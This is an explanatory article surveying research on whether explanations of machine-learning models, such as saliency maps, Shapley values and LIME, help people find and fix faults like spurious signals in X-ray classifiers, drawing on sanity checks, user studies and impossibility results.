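# Does explaining a machine-learning model help to improve it?

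## What explaining a model and improving it each mean

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input into an output using rules fitted to examples. An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label. A tabular model takes a row of columns, such as age, income and late payments, and returns a score. A language model takes text and returns more text. Large models contain millions or billions of fitted numbers, and reading them tells a person almost nothing about why an input led to a particular output. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, try to find out why. In this field, an explanation is any account of why a model gave an output, whether it comes from a mathematical method, a person or the model itself.

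Explaining a model's mistakes is a different task from fixing them. A team can agree completely about why its model makes a mistake and still keep running it unchanged. But fixing mistakes is one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation, and knowing why a model makes a mistake sometimes helps engineers stop it from happening again.

### Five kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column) by how much it contributed to the output. A lender's support staff might tell an applicant that age accounted for 55% of the decision. That example comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), an interview study of organisations that use such methods. Many methods compute the scores by changing the input and recording how the output changes. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and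 Hu, 2018) describes a simple one for tables, which shuffles one column of the test set so that its values land in the wrong rows, and takes the resulting drop in the model's accuracy as that column's importance. To explain a single prediction, a method may compare it with the prediction for a reference input, such as an all-black picture. The choice of reference can change the scores a good deal, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out. Shapley values, the type that Bhatt and colleagues encountered most often, come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, with the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. For images, the scores form a picture called a saliency map, in which the bright regions are the ones that mattered.

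A *concept-based explanation* uses properties that people already have names for, such as "striped" or "bone spur", which are more useful to a radiologist than pixels. One company in the interview study built a system that provides such explanations when it monitors drivers for drowsiness. One network detects closed eyes, another detects yawning, and a simple model combines the results into a verdict, so an engineer can see which signs led to it.

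*Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to an output or an error. An insurance company wanted to tell customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. It used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were given more weight. Bhatt and colleagues report that the calculation was too slow to offer to customers and, worse, that many of the drivers it picked out were outliers, people so unlike everyone else that they influenced every prediction.

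Another kind of explanation is *the model's own words*. A language model asked why it advised against a loan will give a reason, perhaps the applicant's short credit history. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes an early system in which one model chose actions and a second model put the strategy into words. Its builders trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its output could sound right without describing how the first model chose. A modern language model writes both the answer and the reason, but the reason may still not describe how the model reached the answer.

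Finally, researchers can study a model's *internal features*, meaning the patterns that units inside the network respond to. Du and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for both human and animal faces. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can start with an image of random noise, adjust it step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible, and look at the result. This method is white-box, meaning it requires the model's activations and weights, whereas shuffling a column is black-box and requires only inputs and outputs. It is often hard to tell what a single neuron represents. In one language network that Du and colleagues discuss, a few units tracked quotation marks or brackets, but most had no meaning that anyone could find. Partly for that reason, many researchers now train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits the activations into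 a much larger number of features, few of them active at once, and then try to work out what those features represent.

### Accepted explanations and improvements

An *accepted explanation* is one that the people concerned agree on, whether or not it is true of the model. A *faithful* explanation describes what drives the output. Organisations have understandable reasons to want acceptance. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practitioners, found that interpretability work often aims to build trust between colleagues as well as between people and models. Acceptance is also comparatively easy to get, since people can compare an explanation with what they already believe. The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed generally treated domain experts' judgement as the implicit right answer, and for many of them success meant narrowing the gap between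 the explanation and the expert's intuition.

This is an odd way to find faults. One of those companies, which explains credit models, reported that LIME, a rival to Shapley values, gave unexpected explanations that did not fit human intuition. That may count against LIME, whose results are known to vary with the random samples it draws. But if a model relies on something no sensible person would, an accurate explanation should surprise people, and a team that prefers unsurprising explanations will tend to miss the problem. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, similarly criticize studies that ask users how much they trust a model, because a designer who tunes explanations for trust may increase trust without improving anything that trust is supposed to rest on. They would rather measure how well people do a task with and without the explanation.

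An *improvement* is a measured gain in the model's behaviour, such as fewer errors or a smaller gap in error rates between groups of people, on data that nobody used to build or repair it. The data must be fresh because a repaired model can get every example used in the repair right and still do no better on new ones. The source of the fresh data also matters, as an invented example can show.

### The hospital tag

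Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 knee X-rays from one hospital, 500 of arthritic knees and 500 of healthy ones. A small hospital tag appears in the corner of 450 of the arthritic images and 50 of the healthy ones. If the model ignores the bone and answers "arthritic" when there is a tag and "healthy" otherwise, it gets 450 right in each group, or 90% overall. It would score about the same on new X-rays from the same hospital. At a hospital that uses no tags and has equal numbers of arthritic and healthy patients, it would label every knee healthy and be right 50% of the time. The tag is a *spurious signal*, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the disease.

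An engineer makes saliency maps, and in image after image the bright spot sits on the tag. The radiologists, the engineers and the hospital's management all agree that the model reads the tag. They are right, too. Accuracy at the second hospital is still 50%, because nobody has touched the model. (Researchers have planted tags of this kind in real X-rays to see whether explanations expose them.)

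For the agreement to turn into a better model, four things have to hold:

1. The explanation is true of the model.
2. The person who reads it draws the right conclusion.
3. The conclusion points to something that somebody can change.
4. The change works, and does no harm elsewhere.

The explanation in the invented case is true by construction, but an explanation of a real model has to be checked. The natural check is a *counterfactual test*, in which someone pastes a tag onto an untagged image of a healthy knee and sees whether the model's answer changes to "arthritic".

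People can draw a wrong conclusion from a true explanation. Lipton mentions simple models of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight is an exact description of how the model uses vaccination, so someone who takes a positive weight to mean that vaccination causes flu has misread it, and a more faithful explanation would not help. Chen and colleagues think that researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful and then claim that it is useful. They write that how users get from an explanation to a judgement "remains murky". Users could misread even the knee example, since a bright corner on a saliency map could indicate either the tag or the shade of the film around it.

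An explanation can be true and correctly understood but give nobody a way to act on it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which is not detailed enough to help a developer investigate a failure. "It reads the tag" is much more useful, because a hospital can do something about the tags or about which X-rays it collects. The difficulty is in choosing between these responses.

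It can mask the tag. Blacking out the corner of new images before they reach the existing model achieves nothing, since that model then treats every knee as untagged and calls it healthy, and accuracy at the first hospital falls to 50% as well. The engineers have to mask the training images and train again, so that the model has to find something else to go on. Or the hospital can leave the tags alone and collect 400 tagged images of healthy knees and 400 untagged images of arthritic ones. After that the tag predicts nothing:

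| | Arthritic, tag | Arthritic, no tag | Healthy, tag | Healthy, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 images | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| With the 800 new images | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |

Whether it is better to mask the tag or collect new images depends on facts that the explanation "it reads the tag" does not include. Masking is easy if the tag always sits in the same corner. But if the tagged images all come from one scanner that also produces slightly darker pictures, darkness predicts arthritis as well as the tag did. Masking leaves that difference in place, so the retrained model may rely on darkness instead. Collecting new images deals with both signals, provided the new tagged images come from that same scanner, but it requires 800 X-rays.

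A repair may also do harm. Suppose the retrained model does judge the bone, and gets 80% right at both hospitals. Its accuracy has risen 30 points at the hospital without tags but fallen 10 points at the original hospital, and a team that tested only at the original hospital would reject the repair. Whether the loss counts as harm depends on where people will use the model, though most people would say the original 90% was never worth much. Other side effects are more clearly harmful, such as a badly placed mask, which could cover part of the joint.

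Even a successful repair does not show that the explanation helped. A team that simply tried the model at the second hospital would have seen the 50% without a saliency map, and many engineers would then have gathered X-rays from more places anyway. Judging the explanation's contribution therefore requires a *baseline*, the result of the same task done with the same effort and access but without the explanation.

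### Where the question came from

When Lipton wrote his paper, researchers regularly called their models interpretable without defining the word. He found that they meant different things by it. Some meant that a person could follow how the model works, others that a person could extract useful information from it afterwards. Their reasons for wanting either were just as varied, but in each case the score on a test set failed to capture the consequences of errors in use. If the score captured everything that mattered, a sufficiently accurate model would need no explanation.

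His best-known illustration is a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the treatment that produced the pattern. As with the knee X-rays, a test set drawn from the same records could not reveal the fault. This fault is harder to repair, though, because deleting the asthma column, as one would mask the tag on an X-ray, would remove information that doctors have good reason to want taken into account.

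Lipton also warned that people who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He compared them to admissions officers who attribute a decision to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is race or gender. He argued that anyone who offers an after-the-fact explanation should name an objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it.

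Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a way to produce that evidence. They distinguished three levels of evaluation by how close each comes to real use. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task, and researchers judge the explanation by whether the users find more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less. For example, they would judge a system that gives homework hints by how well students do on a later test. The middle level still uses people but simplifies the task, for instance by asking lay people to predict the model's output from the explanation. The least demanding level uses no people and scores the explanation by a formula, such as one that favors explanations with fewer features. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such formulas appropriate mainly where earlier experiments with people had shown that they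 track something useful. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for natural language processing, reported that evaluation on the real application was still rare in that field, because it takes time and has to be built anew for each application.

Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations to find out who was using explanations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and around thirty worked at organisations with some experience of them. The most common users were machine-learning engineers debugging a model before release, although much of the public case for explainability had been about the people affected by a model's decisions. The data scientists without tools wanted them for much the same purpose, to learn why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features to drop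 or what data to gather.

One of their cases is a real example similar to the hospital tag. A company had trained one model to detect smiles and another, on the same videos with different labels, to detect raised cheeks. Saliency maps showed that the cheek detector relied on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. The engineers could see this in a single video, but they could not find a way to combine the maps from 100 million frames, so they did not know how often it happened.

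The study is good evidence that engineers use explanations when they debug, but much weaker evidence that the debugging works, because interviews cannot measure that. Most of the organisations in the second group also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were not a random sample. Bhatt and colleagues list the criteria by which the organisations judged their explanations in eight deployments, five of them for engineers. The criteria are mathematical ones, such as completeness and sensitivity, and none of them is a fall in the model's errors.

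The complaint is still current. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, compare it with ordinary alternatives such as retraining the model or rewording its instructions, and check that the model keeps its unrelated abilities. Though optimistic about the field, they concede that many lines of research do not yet have decisive evidence that their methods beat those alternatives. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, go further and define understanding by the ability to repair: "to understand a mechanism is to be able to fix it when it breaks". They propose to break software agents on purpose, give an AI coding assistant one explanation method at a time, and score each method by how well the repaired agent performs. As a control, the assistant would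 also attempt repairs without any explanation method. They have published the design but have not yet run the pilot.

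## Checking whether an explanation people accept is true and useful

Before changing the model, a team that agrees on an explanation can check whether it is true and whether it lets people do anything they could not do before. Tests that take little effort can detect some kinds of false explanation. Checking usefulness requires experiments with people, and the results have mostly been disappointing.

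### Scrambling the model

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, then wiping out what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test that anyone with access to the weights can run:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image, using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image.
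3. Do the same to the next layer down, and carry on until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original. One measure is rank correlation: order the pixels from most to least important in each map, and calculate how closely the two orders match.
5. If the map hardly changes, reject the method for any job that depends on what the model learned, which includes debugging.

On Inception v3, a standard classifier of photographs, this took 17 rounds of scrambling. The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which builds a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed because its pictures stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

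Adebayo and colleagues found a likely reason by analysing a single-layer network. Neighbouring pixels in a plain patch of an image switch on the same pattern of units, so they have the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. Edges therefore show up in the map whatever the weights are. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

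A hospital tag on a knee X-ray has sharp edges, so an explanation method that behaves like an edge detector could highlight the tag for any network, including one that ignores the tag. The radiologists would have agreed about that picture just as readily.

Some methods fall between passing and failing. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. When Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after several rounds of scrambling the model's layers. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but most of that change was in the signs. With the signs removed, the maps still looked alike because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on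 a black background, for example, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is also zero and the shape of the digit remains visible.

In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network is no better than chance at labelling new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, so someone who looked only at the map might have thought the network worked.

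Passing these tests is weaker evidence for a method than failing them is against it. A method that printed a random pattern calculated from the weights would explain nothing, but it would pass perfectly, because new weights would give a new pattern. Failures are also open to question, because whether a method passes depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contain more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained different networks to name different objects. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. A team would therefore do well to run the test on its own data.

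Other results are closer to the original ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradient unmodified respond to scrambling. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

### Why methods disagree about the same output

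Several methods can pass the scrambling test and still give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

This can happen even when every method works correctly. Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points of risk for each late payment and 1 point for each year of age. A 50-year-old applicant with two late payments scores 70.

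| Method | Late payments | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (effect of one more payment or year) | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient × input (gradient times the applicant's own value) | 20 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients (compared with a 40-year-old who always paid on time) | 20 | 10 |

The gradient ranks late payments above age. Multiplying the gradient by the applicant's own values ranks age first, and comparing the applicant with a 40-year-old who pays on time ranks late payments first again. Each row is a correct answer to a different question. A support worker who tells the applicant that "age mattered most" has chosen one of those questions, probably without realising it.

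Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. On the tables, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients. The gradient disagreed strongly with both gradient × input and integrated gradients. The lending example would produce the same pattern, because its gradient is the same everywhere. Averaging therefore makes no difference, and integrated gradients with a reference of zero equals gradient × input. Krishna and colleagues leave the causes of disagreement to later research, but they suspect that disagreement increases as models become more complex and inputs have more features.

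They measured agreement in six ways, based on what the data scientists said they look at. Suppose two methods pick the same three columns as most important, but only one column has the same position in both lists. *Feature agreement*, the share of columns that the lists have in common, is 100%. *Rank agreement*, the share that also have the same position, is 33%. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 10% for most pairs of methods. For photographs, agreement depended heavily on whether the methods scored large regions of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values, scored regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

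Most people have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of disagreements and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Neither kind of reason is evidence about the model. Of the 14 participants who had faced such disagreements in their own work, only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The rest used a personal rule of thumb or did not know what to do.

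*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare teams from choosing between conflicting explanations, but agreement between methods is not much better evidence of truth than agreement between people, since two methods can miss the same thing.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Shapley values and integrated gradients are popular partly because they obey tidy mathematical rules. One rule is *completeness*, which requires the scores for all the features to add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the reference:

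sum of scores = f(x) − average of f over the reference examples

Here f is the model and x is the input being explained. The reference may be a single example or a set of examples, such as the training data. Another rule, *linearity*, requires that if a model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with both properties can fail to show what the model would do if one feature changed a little, which engineers very often want to know. In an invented example of the problem, three models score loan applicants by income alone. A higher score is better, and the reference is someone who earns 20,000.

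| | Score at 20,000 (reference) | Score at 50,000 (applicant) | Attribution to income | Score at 55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | +20 | 65 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | +20 | 50 |
| Model C | 40 | 40 | 0 | 25 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the reference score. Income therefore has an attribution of +20 under both model A and model B, although a pay rise would increase the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. Under model C the attribution is zero, yet a pay rise would lower the applicant's score by 15 points.

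Neural networks are flexible enough that such a pair of models exists for any attributions. A person who sees only the attributions therefore has no guarantee of doing better than guessing at random when predicting whether the output will rise or fall. The same is true when judging whether a model is sensitive to a watermark on an X-ray, which is almost exactly the problem of the hospital tag.

The theorem is about guarantees across a class of models, so the attributions for a particular model may still be right. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard table and image datasets. They allow that attributions identify a linear model correctly. The plain gradient, which uses no reference, is also reliable for very small changes, though it may mislead about larger ones.

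The theorem also doesn't rule out the simplest approach, which is to query the model many times, for instance by repeating the counterfactual test for the tag on several hundred X-rays. Bilodeau and colleagues report that such direct queries can outperform many complex attribution methods once someone has defined the question. But someone has to suspect the tag before they can test for it. Attributions might still be useful for suggesting what to test, and experiments are needed to determine whether they do this well.

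*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can also fail for much simpler functions, when the input contains just one group of correlated features. The paper suggests that scoring each group as a whole may work better. For the knee X-rays, that might mean giving the tag and the darker film one score together, so the hospital would at least know that masking the tag may not be enough.

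### What people can do after reading an explanation

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether saliency maps help people with two tasks in building models. They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience, excluded one who had misunderstood the directions, and randomly assigned participants to seven groups. One group saw no explanations. The other six each saw one of three kinds of map, either only while studying 32 example images or also while answering the questions.

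The first job was to choose between two networks meant to detect trains and buses. Im and colleagues had trained one on wrongly labelled images, so it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks. Participants said which network they would deploy at a station under different priorities, and which they thought was more likely to be right about each of 12 images. The second job was to predict whether blurring a large part of an image would change a network's answer.

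Two of the maps came from SmoothGrad and GradCAM. Im and colleagues used a rule to draw the third, an "oracle" meant to help as much as a saliency map plausibly could. In the task of choosing between two networks, the difference between their oracle maps always indicated which network was more likely to be right about the image.

| | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
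|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without explanations. The group that had SmoothGrad throughout came closest to a significant difference, but it did worse, at 48.9%.

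Each group had only about six people. The published margins of error are roughly ten points either way, which matches a calculation that treats every answer as independent. Answers from the same person usually are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The study could easily have failed to detect a map that raised accuracy by ten points.

The small sample does not account for the oracle result, however. Anyone who had worked out the rule behind the oracle could have answered nearly every question about individual images correctly, but the people who were shown the oracle got 75.6% overall. They read many different things into it, and one thought that a network "looks for long horizontal smears".

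Im and colleagues say in their abstract that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but their percentages support a narrower claim. In the choice between networks, 5 of the 12 people with an oracle map mentioned that one network mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 1 of 6 people without explanations and 3 of 24 with SmoothGrad or GradCAM. In the blurring task, explanations seem to have done harm. Five of the 6 people without them noticed that blurring did not change the network's answer when it had found no train or bus in the original image, compared with 4 of 12 with the oracle and 3 of 24 with the other maps. One person with GradCAM maps decided that the main problem was vehicles seen at an angle. Maps give people a lot of detail about each image, and they may build theories on that detail while missing a simple rule that holds for all the images. People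 who described the models accurately did not reliably make better choices, perhaps because some who noticed the mistake with cars did not think it was important.

Professional data scientists also read too much into explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 of them at a large technology company explore a model that predicts income from census data. The researchers had built in six common problems. For instance, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. Five participants used SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per column of data so that a person can look at each curve directly.

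Participants identified 2.5 of the six problems on average, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the jump at age 38, had no idea why it was there, and decided that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it. Kaur and colleagues' study shows that people can see evidence of a fault and accept it. But it had no group without a tool, so it does not show whether the tools made people better or worse at finding problems.

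A survey of 197 data scientists then tested how closely people examine such charts. About half of them saw charts on which the researchers had swapped the column names to make the least important columns appear the most important. These people found the model less reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did and were no more likely to voice a suspicion about it. Fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant. People with more experience of machine learning tended to be less willing to deploy the model.

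Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran much larger experiments with a control. They gave 3,800 people functionally identical models for estimating property prices, and varied only the number of features and whether people could see how the model worked. People who could see inside a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when they should have, and seeing how the model worked made people worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to take in. This is worrying for anyone who hopes transparency will reveal faults, since an engineer has to notice a mistake before fixing it.

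### Where explanations did help

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, found a clear benefit for one kind of explanation. They used models that judge whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. People are right about 60% of the time on this task and the models almost 90%, so it is a good test because people have few correct intuitions about it. The 173 participants guessed the model's answer for each review, then edited the text to make the model less confident without changing the experience described. They worked through 20 training reviews, for which most groups had explanations, and 10 test reviews, for which nobody did. All participants, with or without explanations, could watch the model's confidence change after each edit.

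None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the model's answer. For BERT, an early neural language model, LIME and integrated gradients did not help people edit test reviews to change its answer either. People who had studied LIME's highlights reversed BERT's answer on 7.7% of the test reviews, compared with 13.6% for integrated gradients and 12.4% for people without explanations. Participants did pay attention to LIME. In the training reviews, 67% of their first word substitutions were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, but those edits had little effect on BERT.

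For another group, Arora and colleagues trained a simple model, which gives each word a fixed weight, to imitate BERT's answers on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. They listed the 20 words this model associated most strongly with genuine reviews and the 20 it associated most strongly with fake ones. People who had seen this list during training, along with highlights based on the same weights, reversed BERT's answer on 31.6% of the test reviews. People who had only the highlights did so on 21.3%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over having no explanation.

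The list probably worked because it described how BERT behaves in general and was short enough to remember. A highlighted review only shows what mattered in that review, so the reader has to work out the general rule. Being able to try out edits cannot by itself explain the difference, since everyone could do it, but it may have helped people find out which words on the list were worth using. The result also fits what Bilodeau and colleagues say about queries, since people who could already query BERT directly got no measurable benefit on new reviews from having seen LIME or integrated gradients.

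Simplicity seems to matter in other studies too. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people could predict models with two features but not the version with eight. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people read charts of the additive model more accurately than charts from SHAP. Im and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which LIME significantly improved people's ability to predict the effect of a change, but it used a made-up problem with only two variables. None of these results shows that the same explanations would work on a large image or language model.

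In one study, help with the task worked better than an explanation of the model. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment modelled on peer review, in which an organiser matches each submitted paper with a suitable reviewer. Participants did a simplified version of this task by matching documents. Highlights from popular explanation methods made them more confident, and most said the highlights were helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, the highlights left out the phrase about rising river levels that distinguished the right document from the others. Highlights that marked similar passages in the two documents being compared, without giving any information about the model, led to better decisions than either the scores alone or the explanations.

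Chen and Talwalkar also worked with fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial technology company, and found that LIME, SHAP and a third method brought no improvement over showing the model's score alone. Because studies with professionals are slow and expensive, their group developed a cheaper check to run first. They train a second model to do the user's task from exactly the information the user would see, including the explanation. If the second model does badly, the explanation probably lacks information people need. At Feedzai, the check gave the same negative result as the study with analysts. The check can rule out an explanation that contains too little information, but it doesn't show whether people will understand one that contains enough. For example, people misread the oracle maps of Im and colleagues, which would probably have passed the check easily.

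## Finding a fault nobody knew about

Explanations have a much better record of confirming suspected faults than of discovering unknown ones, although the most famous demonstrations suggested that they could do both. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag in X-rays knows which images to examine and what to look for. She can make saliency maps for a few tagged images, or run a counterfactual test. If she has never thought about tags, she has to notice one among everything else that the maps highlight, and then realise that it has nothing to do with the disease.

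### Wolves in snow and horses with a source tag

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. For an image classifier, LIME hides random combinations of patches in an image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results, which gives each patch a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated it on a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies, and the patches with the largest weights showed snow.

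The researchers caused this fault themselves, by choosing training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. These included a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

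That is a large change, but nearly half the students had thought of snow without LIME. Some of the others might have noticed it just by looking at the same pictures again, and the experiment had no group that looked twice without explanations. The researchers had also picked out the two pictures that revealed the classifier's fault, while an engineer with 10,000 pictures has to find such pictures herself.

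Nobody had planted the fault that Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its questioner.) They studied an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text in a lower corner naming their source. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for unusual behaviour by sorting saliency maps into groups:

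1. Make a map for every image labelled "horse".
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, so that fine detail matters less.
3. Link each map to the maps that most resemble it.
4. Divide the maps into groups that have many links inside them and few links between them.
5. Look at some images from each group and work out what their bright areas have in common.

Step 4 uses spectral clustering, which also suggests how many groups there are. Let W be the matrix of links between maps, and D the diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. If the maps fall into four groups with no links between groups, D − W has four eigenvalues equal to zero. If there are a few links between groups, it has four small eigenvalues and then a jump, so a jump after the fourth suggests four groups.

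The maps were bright on the horse and its rider in some groups, and in the corner with the text in others. As a counterfactual test, Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the text onto a photograph of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

Grouping the maps is most valuable when the signal is rare. If a fifth of the images have the tag, someone who opens ten maps at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tagged image. If only 1% have it, the chance is about 40% even after 50 maps. Clustering uses every map. But it groups maps that are bright in the same places, so it works much better for a tag that stays in one corner than for one that moves around. Someone still has to look at each group and recognise a fault.

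### Planting a fault on purpose

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a fault that nobody knew about. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For some of the models, they first added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

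To make sure that a model depended on the signal, they took images that did not have it and that the model put in some other class, then added it:

spurious score = P(answer with the signal is the linked class, given that the answer without it was not)

The researchers counted a model as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. From this large-scale counterfactual test, they knew which models were faulty and where an accurate saliency map should be bright.

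They then defined three measures. In these measures, E_faulty(x) is the explanation of the faulty model's answer for image x, E_normal(x) is the explanation of the normal model's answer for the same image, x+s is the image with the signal added, and S measures how similar two explanations are.

- *Known-signal detection* is S(E_faulty(x+s), ideal), where the ideal map is bright only on the signal. A high value is good.
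- *Cause for concern* is S(E_faulty(x), E_normal(x)). It describes the position of someone who has not come across the signal and sees only ordinary images. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's explanations look normal.
- *False alarm* is S(E_normal(x+s), E_faulty(x+s)). A high value is bad, because a model that ignores the signal appears to use it. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

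For saliency maps, S was a standard measure of visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

For the tag on hand X-rays, known-signal detection was between 0.65 and 0.81, but this result is less encouraging when compared with the variant of the false-alarm measure. The table shows how closely the maps matched the ideal map when the model used the tag and when it did not.

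| | Hands: uses tag | Hands: ignores tag | Knees: uses tag | Knees: ignores tag | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the knee images, SmoothGrad's maps were almost equally close to the ideal whether or not the model used the tag. On the dog images, the gradient's maps were slightly closer to the ideal when the model ignored the tag. So a bright tag on a map is weak evidence that the model uses it, even for an engineer who already suspects the tag. Blur was even harder to detect, with known-signal detection between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks.

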